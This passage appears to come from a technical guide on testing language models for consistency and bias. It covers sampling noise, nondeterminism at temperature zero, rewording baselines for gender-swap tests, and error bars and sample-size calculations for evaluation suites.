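The earlier figure of less than 20% comes from the first row, since 6% is about a fifth of 31%. Fluri and colleagues report this control only for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 had strong violations on just 12.5% of the paraphrased questions, so if it was equally noisy, noise could have accounted for about half of them. Each forecast in the control was the median of several runs, which would have removed some of the noise.

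Dividing one rate by the other gives only a rough guide. If each forecast has noise of 0.05, forecasts for two paraphrases with no real gap differ by more than 0.2 only about 0.5% of the time, but those with a real gap of 0.15 do so 24% of the time. A baseline made of unchanged prompts contains no pairs with a real gap, so it misses violations caused by a real gap and noise together. It also misses cases where noise hides a real gap just above the threshold.

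Jeung and colleagues found far less noise relative to the effect of wording. They had seven models score 300 combinations of a robot video and an instruction, ten times each. Rewording the instruction from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" changed one model's score for the same video from 1 to 5 out of 5.

A standard deviation of 0.09 is tiny on this scale. A tester would get it if all ten scores were identical for 70% of the combinations and one score differed from the rest by a point for the other 30%. Because variances add, the comparison should use squares, and 0.09² is about 3% of 0.52². Subtracting this random variance lowers the standard deviation across paraphrases only from 0.52 to about 0.51. Faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain the rest, because people found a change of meaning in only one of 169 sampled paraphrases that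 had passed the filter.

The product recommendations were much noisier. Jack and colleagues, who work for a company in this market, put questions such as "best CRM" (software for managing customer relationships) to OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of brands on both divided by the number on at least one. Rewording "best CRM" as "top CRM", or changing a question into a request, reduced the average overlap to 0.29, slightly below the 0.33 between the two companies' models on an unchanged prompt.

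An overlap of 0.29 between answers to different wordings means a disagreement of 0.71, but repeating the same prompt already produced a disagreement of 0.39 to 0.50. Noise therefore accounts for more than half of the raw disagreement between wordings. Some of that noise comes from outside the language model, because repeated runs of the same prompt often found different websites.

The baseline also came from a separate set of 50 prompts. If those prompts had more stable answers than the roughly 20 in the paraphrase test, the effect of wording would look larger than it is. Jack and colleagues ran every paraphrase 20 times, so they could have used those runs to calculate a baseline for the prompts they reworded.

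When the prompts included added requirements, such as a country or a company size, the overlap fell to 0.135. These results shouldn't count as inconsistency, since a small start-up and a large bank may well need different software.

### Temperature zero still isn't deterministic

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can give different answers on most commercial services, so consistency tests still have to account for random variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns users that identical requests may produce slightly different output.

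The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each 0.004 disappears in rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

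Rounding can make answers vary between runs only if the order of addition also varies. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. Horace He argued in a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI lab Thinking Machines, that this is the main reason the services' answers vary. The post, as quoted by Willison (2025), says that the load on the server changes unpredictably and the batch size changes with it. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

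Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batching on small open models. They ran the same texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the model's top choice for the next word at 32,640 positions. The top choice changed at 62 of them (0.19%), and in all 62 cases the two leading candidates had been almost tied. Running the texts alone twice gave identical results.

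Rare changes add up over a long answer because each new word depends on those before it. If every step had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, 43% of 300-step answers would change somewhere. In a training experiment with school maths problems, 53.8% of answers differed in at least one place when the model processed problems one at a time rather than in batches of 32. Training the model to separate its top two candidates for the next word more clearly reduced this to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

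Scores vary less than the text does, because different texts often contain the same answer. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, when prompts were repeated at temperature zero, distinct texts made up about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and about 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of a question-answering system at temperature zero differed by at most 13 correct answers out of 1,540. Totals can hide changes, because a question that becomes right offsets one that becomes wrong. Faghih and colleagues compared individual answers and found that correctness differed between repeated runs at temperature zero in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

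*M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, makes a reasonable case for using temperature zero even though some variation remains. That variation mostly affects answers where the model is nearly undecided, while sampling at a higher temperature can change any answer the model is less than certain about. Temperature zero helps reasoning models least, because an early change can alter the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

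Testers who run the model themselves can make its output fully deterministic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changes at any of the 32,640 positions when they stored numbers at higher precision, which roughly doubles the memory and computation. Software that always adds numbers in the same order also works, with a similar slowdown. Users of a commercial service generally can't control either.

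A setup can appear deterministic in one test and still vary under other conditions. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching 512-token texts had no effect on the top two scores at any batch size they tried. With 384-token texts, batches of 32 also had no effect, but batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the two scores at more than half of the positions. Testing only the 512-token texts would have missed this variation. Similarly, rerunning a prompt on an idle machine doesn't show whether the output would repeat on a busy server.

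### What one repeatable answer hides

Running a model deterministically doesn't remove the uncertainty that produces noise at higher temperatures. Suppose the model answers with a single word, "yes" or "no", and its chance of picking "yes" at a temperature of one is 52% under one wording and 48% under another. At temperature zero, it always answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, although the probabilities barely differ. Rerunning the questions gives the same contradiction every time, so the correction finds no noise to subtract.

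Testing at temperature zero can just as easily hide a large effect of wording. If the model has a 95% chance of answering "yes" to one wording and a 55% chance for the other, it always answers "yes" to both at temperature zero and passes, even though the gap between the two chances is ten times as large as in the first case.

If the model reasons before answering, temperature zero can select an answer that most sampled runs wouldn't give. Suppose the most likely opening of the reasoning has a 40% chance and always leads to "no", while several less likely openings share the other 60% and all lead to "yes". At temperature zero, the model always answers "no".

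Rerunning a prompt can miss inconsistency that paraphrasing it reveals. RoboReward-8B, one of the seven models in the robot study, ran locally at temperature zero. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.00 over ten runs but 0.18 across paraphrases.

If rewording a yes-or-no question moves the probability of "yes" from 52% to 48%, a model run at temperature zero will contradict itself every time. The inconsistency is real for a product that runs at temperature zero, because its users will see it. But any trivial edit might have changed the answer, so a tester shouldn't attribute the contradiction to that particular rewording without a baseline that measures how often harmless edits change the answer. If the product will run at another temperature, the test should use that temperature.

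### One answer or the average answer

Whether to subtract the noise depends on what the tester wants to know. Here are three models that answer the same question in two wordings:

| | Model A | Model B | Coin flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes", first wording | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Chance of "yes", second wording | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Single answers disagree | 42% | 42% | 50% |
| Average disagreement within a wording | 33% | 42% | 50% |
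| Corrected disagreement | 9% | 0% | 0% |

The corrected figure is the right one for judging whether a model has a stable position on a question and whether wording shifts it. Wording is a problem only for Model A, so a developer can look for the phrase that misleads it but would find no such phrase for Model B.

That distinction doesn't help people who receive a single answer. If Model B decided bail, two defendants with identical records would get different decisions 42% of the time. Few courts would accept this, even though the model isn't biased towards either defendant, and that supports Fluri and colleagues' strict view of noise. The corrected figure also shouldn't be reported alone, because it gives a perfect score to the coin flipper, which ignores the question. Reporting the raw and corrected figures together avoids both problems.

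An average can also hide differences between distributions. If a model always forecasts 50% under one wording, and forecasts 20% or 80% with equal probability under another, the averages match. Fluri and colleagues discuss a related case in which a model predicts that the men's 100-metre record will be between 9.50 and 9.55 seconds in 2025, and between 9.45 and 9.58 in 2030. One can pick a time from each range so that the record doesn't get slower, but the upper limit rises even though a record time can only fall. They tested whether the median forecasts were in the right order, which is stricter than requiring only that some consistent pair exists but more lenient than requiring the whole ranges to be consistent.

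Noise also matters when people give a model the same task more than once. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99.97% of the time, but all five will succeed only 33% of the time. A programmer with automatic tests can retry until an attempt passes, while a company that sends answers straight to customers needs every answer to be right.

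Repeating one prompt overestimates reliability in the second case, because customers word their questions differently. Faghih and colleagues compared five runs of one wording with one run of each of five wordings. With different wordings, the chance that all five answers were right fell by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points, and the chance that at least one was right rose by 1.1 to 9.7 points.

### What averaging and voting change

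Averaging several forecasts reduces the noise but leaves any real inconsistency unchanged. With five runs each for a claim and its denial, the standard deviation of the sum of the two probabilities falls from 0.071 to 0.032. For a consistent model, that sum then differs from 1 by more than 0.1 on about 0.2% of pairs instead of 16%.

The median is often better than the mean when a model occasionally misreads the question. If three runs give 10%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 37%, which matches none of the answers, while the median is 10%. But a user who asks once still has a one in three chance of getting the 90%.

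Majority voting on yes-or-no answers has a less predictable effect, because it changes the real inconsistency as well as the noise. The table shows how often the two wordings produce different majority answers over several runs each.

| Chance of "yes" under each wording | One run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 42% | 27% | under 1% |
| 90% and 60% | 42% | 32% | 7% |
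| 60% and 40% | 52% | 57% | 86% |

Majority voting makes each wording more likely to produce its more common answer. If that answer is the same for both wordings, the disagreement gradually disappears, including the part that the wording caused. If the wordings favour different answers, even slightly, voting makes a contradiction nearly certain. With enough votes, the result is much like that of a one-word answer at temperature zero.

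Averaging scores over different wordings rather than repeated runs can reduce both problems. Jeung and colleagues generated five more variants of each paraphrased instruction and averaged the scores. The robot models gave contradictory results less often and their scores became more accurate, but some videos still changed from failure to success depending on which paraphrase the variants came from. Five rewrites of one sentence probably share many of its quirks, so their average keeps part of its bias.

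All of these methods multiply the number of calls to the model, and the improved score applies only if the deployed system averages or votes in the same way. If a tester takes the median of six forecasts but the product shows users the first one, the product will be less consistent than the test suggests.

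## Gender swaps in medical questions: ordinary rewording as the control

Rerunning an unchanged prompt shows how much of a model's inconsistency is sampling noise. If its answers change more often after an edit, the edit had some effect, but the tester still doesn't know which part of it was responsible. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 multiple-choice medical questions whose answers shouldn't depend on it. A small, 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When the researchers left the gender alone and had another model paraphrase a single sentence, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.1% of the questions, so the 14.9% figure alone isn't good evidence of gender bias.

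A larger version, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to only 13 questions. The larger model was more consistent overall, but there is some evidence that gender in particular affected its answers.

### What else a gender swap changes

Replacing "he" with "she" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the wording, and harmless changes in wording often change a model's answers. A text can also convey gender in many other ways, such as "male", "husband" or a first name, and swapping each one introduces different incidental changes.

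Medical trials have a similar problem. If patients take a drug dissolved in a sweet drink, comparing them with patients who took nothing can't separate the drug's effect from the drink's. A rerun baseline is like giving patients nothing. Yang and colleagues propose a rewording baseline, which is like giving them the drink without the drug.

### Matching the length of the edit

The rewording has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues paraphrased patient descriptions and tested whether Llama 3.1 8B changed its advice on whether the patient could manage at home. It did so in 6% of cases when they paraphrased 5% of the tokens (words or word fragments), and in 14% when they paraphrased 60%. A gender swap that changes two words would therefore look harmless if it were compared with a complete rewrite.

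They therefore measured the share of tokens that each targeted edit changed, and had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed the same share. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of that share. If it failed, they normally used the closest attempt that changed less than the target. In one case, about a patient whose arms ache after sneezing, the gender swap changes one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase changes "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense".

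As a second control, they put the same irrelevant sentence in front of every description: "A family member came with me to the appointment." This control is much easier to produce, but the added sentence doesn't match the edit in length. As a third control, they ran the unchanged prompts repeatedly.

Matching worked for 196 of the 200 gender edits but often failed for edits to the patient's tone, which typically changed more than half of the tokens. A more colourful version of the sneezing case changed 222 tokens, while the closest paraphrase changed only 142. That paraphrase also adds a question from the patient about whether to "consider this urgent", so it is not a neutral rewording in a test of medical urgency.

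### Testing the difference

For each question, the tester now has two changes to compare, one caused by the gender swap and one by the paraphrase. Yang and colleagues measured their size partly with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which runs from 0 to 1 like the total variation distance. If P and Q are the model's answer probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

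where the sums run over the possible answers. Here is an invented example with five questions:

| Question | JSD, gender swap | JSD, paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The average difference is 0.02. A paired t-test divides this by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences (0.032) divided by the square root of the number of questions. That gives t = 0.02/0.014 = 1.4. If the gender swap had no more effect than the paraphrase, a value at least this high would occur about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the swap has a larger effect. With 20 questions in the same pattern, t would be 3.1 and the probability about 0.3%.

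Pairing helps because some questions are sensitive to any edit. Question 3 has a high distance in both columns, and subtracting one distance from the other removes most of the part common to both.

The gender swap flipped the answers to 137 of the 919 questions (14.9%), and the paraphrase flipped 130 (14.1%). Because a flip rate is a single number for the whole set, Yang and colleagues used a bootstrap to test the difference. They drew 919 questions at random from the original 919, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They kept each question's two results together and recalculated the difference between the flip rates. In 27% of 10,000 such draws, the gender swap produced no more flips than the paraphrase, so its lead of seven questions could easily be chance.

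### MedPerturb with a control

Yang and colleagues then revisited a result from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). Gourabathina and colleagues gave four models and 36 medical students edited descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed a test or other medical resource. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone uncertain ("maybe", "sort of") or colourful ("wow", "really"). Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that these edits influenced the models more than the students.

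Their measure was mutual information, which is high if the answer to the original description predicts the answer to the edited one. It has a serious flaw when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a model recommends a test for 99 of 100 patients and changes no recommendations after the edit. Its mutual information is 0.06. A group of students who recommend tests for half of the patients and change ten recommendations score 0.37, so they look far more stable. The models in this study recommended tests for nearly everyone and home care for almost no one, so the comparison with the students is unreliable even before any control for wording.

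Yang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models on 100 of the descriptions. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 comparisons with the matched paraphrases. To allow for the number of tests, they required a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Only five comparisons passed, all for the colourful tone on the smaller model and none for a gender edit.

The effect was less rare than "five of 120" suggests, because the five measures are calculated from the same answers. The five successes come from two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. They are a little uncertain, because many of the paraphrases matched to the colourful edits changed too few tokens. But on the question about managing at home, the colourful tone flipped 17 percentage points more answers than the paraphrases did, which is probably too large a difference for this mismatch to explain.

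For the rerun baseline, Yang and colleagues ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers by more than sampling noise could explain. Twelve of these 14 changes did not exceed the paraphrase baseline, but ten of the 12 came from tone edits, so there was little sign of a gender effect for the paraphrase baseline to remove.

The drop from 14 to two isn't entirely due to the paraphrases. The rerun test compared ten sampled answers per prompt and looked for any difference. The paraphrase test used exact probabilities for two of its five measures and the majority of three sampled answers for the other three. It also required one change to be larger than another, which is harder to show. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but don't try to separate the causes.

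*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to MedPerturb, used a different control. It kept only cases where the majority of three physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the edits, to make sure that the edits hadn't changed anything medically important. On these cases, the edits lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. The physicians' accuracy was stable largely because of how the cases were selected, since the right answer was defined as their original majority recommendation. The models' drops are real, but without a rewording baseline, they could come from any change of wording.

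### A gender effect that survived

Some effects of swapping gender remain after comparison with the control. Yang and colleagues had two Qwen3 models choose the profession for each of 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They then swapped the gender in each biography and compared the result with that of a matched paraphrase.

To measure the direction of the effect, they used the log-odds of "professor". Let Δ be the log-odds after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, and let d be 1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made them male. They fitted

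Δ = β × d + error

Suppose that swapping male to female lowers the log-odds by 0.7 on average, and swapping female to male raises them by 0.3. With equal numbers of each swap, β is the average of −0.7 and −0.3, or −0.5, because the sign is reversed for swaps to male. If swapping also tends to push the model towards "nurse" for reasons unrelated to gender, that push cancels out because half of the swaps go in each direction.

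The estimates were −0.52 for the smaller model and −0.49 for the larger, far beyond what chance could explain. A shift of −0.5 in log-odds would lower a probability of 50% to 38%, but these models' probabilities were rarely near 50%. Their log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and a log-odds of 15 means odds of more than three million to one. The gender swap therefore flipped the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

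This method detects whether a model's answers change with gender, but it can't determine whether they should. Since most nurses are women, gender is some evidence of profession when a biography is vague, but it shouldn't matter when the biography describes the person's work in detail.

### Why distances detect more than flips

Flip rates miss some large shifts in probability and count some trivial ones, as the temperature-zero examples showed. The JSD ranks such shifts more sensibly. It is 0.021 if the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, which leaves the most likely answer unchanged, and only 0.001 if it falls from 52% to 48%, which changes that answer to "no".

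On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess of flips for the smaller model was no longer significant (p = 0.09), but the JSD still showed clear evidence of a gender effect (p = 0.00002). In simulations with known effects, tests based on distances also detected moderate shifts that tests based on flip rates nearly always missed. The simulations somewhat favored distances, because these used exact probabilities while the flips came from randomly sampled answers.

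Answer probabilities can also show a bias that doesn't appear in the chosen answers. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) asked Jev questions about people that couldn't be answered from the text. Jev chose "unknown" 99.5% of the time, but the probabilities it gave to the other options leaned towards the stereotype.

Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, and the probability of the next word gives little information about a long written answer. In either case, the tester has to estimate the distributions by running each prompt many times, which costs much more.

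### Can the control hide a real effect?

A paraphrase that accidentally changes a question's meaning will change some answers for good reason. This raises the baseline, so a real gender effect has to be larger to stand out. Yang and colleagues accept this but reply that the error makes the test conservative, and that a negative result means only that any gender effect was indistinguishable from the effect of rewording, not that there was none.

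They also checked that the test could detect an obvious effect. After swapping the gender, they asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger, while the paraphrases flipped almost none. This shows that the test can detect a large effect, but not that it can detect a small one. If exactly one of the two edits flipped the answer in ten of the 100 MedPerturb cases, and nine of those ten flips came from the gender swap, the p-value would be about 0.01, which is still too high to count as significant.

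Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models judge job, loan and emergency-room cases that differed only in names suggesting race and gender. None of 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect. To show roughly how large a bias the study would have missed, they also planted biases of known size in their data. In the emergency-room rankings, their analysis measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but couldn't distinguish the smaller one from zero.

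A more serious weakness is that distances and flip rates ignore direction. Suppose a demographic edit raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1 in every case, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half of the cases and lowers them by 1 in the other half. The average distances may be about the same, so the test would detect no difference, even though the demographic edit always favours the same group.

The study's reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, may have missed a consistent shift in one direction. Changing the person from white to Black raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of answering "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a 50% probability to 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes exceeded the paraphrase baseline, but all of the tests compared the sizes of the shifts and ignored their direction. Yang and colleagues considered their regression less suitable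 here because each profile was compared with a single reference person, but they could still have compared the average signed shifts. They didn't test for direction in MedPerturb either, so a small but consistent gender bias remains possible there.

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) used a narrower control and recorded the direction of score changes as well as their size. It inserted "White", "Black" or the irrelevant word "standing" at the same point in the text. Averaged over five models, "Black" raised the score on a selection task by 0.102 and "standing" lowered it by 0.008, so the difference attributed to the demographic word was 0.110.

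The importance of direction is clearest in Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*. They had models rate the urgency of 9,346 emergency cases on a five-level scale, at temperature zero, with the patient as a man and as a woman. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Difference between the two versions | Rating changed | Woman rated less urgent, for each time the man was |
|---|---|---|
| None (both without name, age or gender) | 11.9% | 1.00 |
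| Another name of the same gender | 9.9% | – |
| Gender | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 |

Young and Matthews present the first row as an attempt to reduce bias. It also works as a rerun baseline, because without a name, age or gender the two versions should be identical. The flip rate was no higher when the gender changed than in this baseline. But when the ratings differed, the woman got the less urgent one 1.57 times as often as the man. This imbalance amounts to about 2.4% of all pairs, and comparing flip rates alone would have missed it.

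Their results for Gemini-3-Flash are harder to interpret because the edited versions ran on a different cloud service from the originals, and a control must differ from the targeted edit only in the factor under test. Reruns changed 0.4% of ratings, the gender swap 19.2%, and another name of the same gender 18.5%. The change of service may account for much of both higher figures, so they make a weaker case for a rewording baseline than they appear to.

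### When rewording is the fault

Whether rewording belongs in the control depends on the relation being tested. If a suite tests whether paraphrases get the same answer, sensitivity to rewording is the fault it is meant to detect. DeepSeek-R1's 14.1% is then the result, and the right control is a rerun of the unchanged prompt. Subtracting a rewording baseline would remove the effect being measured.

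*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) applies the same principle to irrelevant context. It counts any effect of the added text as inconsistency, so it has to show that the text is irrelevant. Across 26 models, the additions raised the number of correct answers about as often as they lowered it. This makes a general bias unlikely, but individual additions could still have helped or misled the models.

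When linked questions are meant to differ in something other than wording, such as gender, rewording is the control. Tests that pair a claim with its denial need the same control, because the two differ in wording as well as in logic. Imel and Jin compared negations with paraphrases and showed that the models they tested had a problem with negation beyond their general sensitivity to wording.

If a model gives a man and a woman different diagnoses when their gender is irrelevant, at least one diagnosis is wrong, even if any change of wording could have caused the difference. But the cause affects which remedy is likely to work. Telling a model to ignore gender is unlikely to help if it reacts to every change of wording, and can make its answers less consistent. When Young and Matthews told GPT-4.1-Nano to disregard demographics, the share of ratings that changed with the patient's gender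 and name rose from 9.9% to 38.1%.

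## Error bars, repeats and sample size

If a model violates a relation on 36 of 200 tuples, its violation rate is 18%, but another 200 tuples of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much such figures vary. For a rate p and n independent tuples, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.18 × 0.82/200) = 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so here it runs from about 13% to 23%. Halving its width takes four times as many tuples.

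### Tuples that share a base question

The tuples in an automated suite are seldom independent. One question about a Moon landing can produce a negation, a paraphrase, a consequence and a conjunction, and a model that misreads the question may fail all four. If tuples come in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

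With groups of four and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the standard error grows by a factor of √1.9, or 1.38, from 2.7 to 3.7 points. The interval widens to about 11% to 25%, and the 200 tuples give about the same precision as 105 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller (2024) calculated standard errors with and without grouping related questions for tests of Anthropic's models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, grouping made it 3.05 times as large.

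Miller's formula works directly from the data, so the groups needn't be equal in size. It takes each tuple's score, 1 for a violation and 0 for a pass, and subtracts the average score. It then sums the results within each group, squares each sum, and adds the squares. The standard error is the square root of that total, divided by the number of tuples. In the example, four violations in one group contribute (4 × 0.82)² = 10.8 to the total, while four violations that share no base question would contribute 4 × 0.82² = 2.7.

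A bootstrap can also account for groups if it resamples base questions together with all their tuples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases. Conjunctions are harder to group because each one combines two base questions, so the groups can overlap. The simplest solution is to put each base question in only one pair and treat everything built from that pair as one group.

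### Variation between tuples and between runs

The variation in a score has two parts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them with the law of total variance:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between runs of the same question

Suppose a tenth of the tuples produce a violation in 90% of runs, and the rest in 10%. The overall rate is 18%, and the total variance is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476. Each tuple's result varies between runs with variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The remaining 0.0576 comes from differences between tuples.

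Rerunning the same 200 tuples measures only the variation between runs. If the tester ran the suite five times and averaged the rates, the standard error calculated from the spread of those rates would be about √(0.09/5/200), or 0.9 points. The correct standard error for new tuples of the same kind also includes the variation between tuples, and is √((0.0576 + 0.09/5)/200), or 1.9 points.

Published error bars often account only for variation between reruns. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which ranks models on 89 computer tasks, is one example. Its published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recalculated the intervals to allow also for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the model, and the wider intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

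Lowering the temperature makes reruns agree more but doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. On CRUXEval, a set of programming questions, Wang found that most of the variation came from differences between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This shift is a disadvantage because averaging over repeats can reduce only the variation between runs.

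### Comparing two models on the same tuples

To compare two models, the tester should give both the same tuples and look at the difference on each one. Here is an invented result for 200 independent tuples:

| | B violates | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A violates | 18 | 18 |
| A passes | 6 | 158 |

A's inconsistency rate is 18% and B's is 12%. If these rates came from separate samples, the 6-point difference would have a standard error of 3.6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. McNemar's test uses only the 24 tuples on which the models differ. A is the inconsistent model in 18 of these and B in 6. If the models were equally consistent, each tuple would be equally likely to fall either way, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 2.3%. This is reasonably good evidence that B is more consistent.

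The same data can be used to calculate a standard error for the gap between the models. The variance per tuple is the share of tuples on which the models differ minus the square of the gap, or 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.116. Dividing by the 200 tuples and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.4 points. For severity, the tester can subtract one model's score from the other's on each tuple and use the paired t-test described for the gender swaps. If tuples share base questions, the differences need to be grouped as before.

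Pairing cancels whatever makes a question hard for both models, but not the variation between runs, which is independent for each model. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, after pairing, variation between runs usually exceeded variation between questions. Averaging several runs can therefore make a paired comparison much more sensitive. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

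| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate samples, averaged runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang's measurements all concern accuracy. The division of the variance is arithmetic, so it also applies to violation rates and severity scores, but the finding about which part is larger may not. Pairing works well for accuracy because models tend to get the same questions wrong, but they may not break consistency on the same tuples. Variation between runs could also matter even more, because a violation depends on two or more answers, each with its own noise. A pilot run of the suite can show whether the accuracy results carry over. With only a few runs per tuple, leftover noise makes the variance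 between tuples look too large, so the tester has to subtract it, as with the gaps within a single tuple.

Before starting, the tester can calculate how many independent tuples would detect a gap of δ in 80% of attempts, at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference)/δ²

For the 6-point gap above, this gives 254 tuples. For a 3-point gap, with the models differing on the same share of tuples, it gives about 1,040. Miller uses the same approach to recommend at least 1,000 questions for new tests, but the example behind that number contains an arithmetic error. Calculated correctly, its assumptions give about 730.

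Even large tests can be too small for the comparisons people make with them. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, the test was too small to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. After grouping the questions by subject, it was too small for six of the pairs.

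A larger sample doesn't correct a biased scorer. When two models are compared, an AI judge that decides whether answers match may be stricter with one model's writing style than with the other's. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that high agreement with human raters doesn't prevent false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was greatest when agreement was almost perfect, possibly because a judge with a small, steady bias adds little random variation to hide it. Arawjo recommends having people score a sample and using their scores to correct the comparison.

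### More tuples or more repeats

With N independent tuples and K runs of each, the variance of the measured rate is

(σ_t² + σ_r²/K)/N

where σ_t² is the variance between tuples and σ_r² the variance between runs. If new tuples are free and the budget pays for a fixed number of runs, it is best to run as many tuples as possible once each. The only reason to repeat any of them is to measure the noise.

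Messing tested this on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. Asking each question three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as a plan that spent the budget on new questions, then on new wordings once the questions ran out.

New tuples usually aren't free, because someone has to write and check them. If a new tuple costs c times as much as one run, the best number of runs is

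K = √(c × σ_r²/σ_t²)

In the earlier example, σ_r² is 0.09 and σ_t² is 0.0576, so K is 1.25 × √c. If a new tuple costs as much as 16 runs, K is 5. With a budget of 2,100 runs, each tuple then costs 16 + 5 = 21, which pays for 100 tuples. Other choices give larger errors:

| Runs per tuple | Tuples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 116 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 100 | 2.7 points |
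| 20 | 58 | 3.3 points |

Here the tester checks each run separately instead of averaging the forecasts first.

The number of repeats can also vary from tuple to tuple. *Position* (2025) proposes running a small pilot, then giving each question further runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. A tuple that produces a violation half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that produces a violation 10% of the time has 0.3, so they would get further runs in a ratio of five to three.

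A very small pilot can badly distort the violation rate. With two pilot runs, a tuple with a 10% chance of a violation gives the same result twice 82% of the time. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no more runs, and its estimated rate usually stays at zero. If only tuples whose pilot results differed got 18 more runs, the estimate for a tuple with a 10% violation rate, calculated from all its runs, would average 3.5%. Giving every tuple at least one later run and using only the later runs for the estimate removes the bias.

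Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a budget between tasks and repeats and use disagreement between runs to calculate the confidence interval. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, their intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%, with the same number of outputs (1,100).

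### When there are no violations

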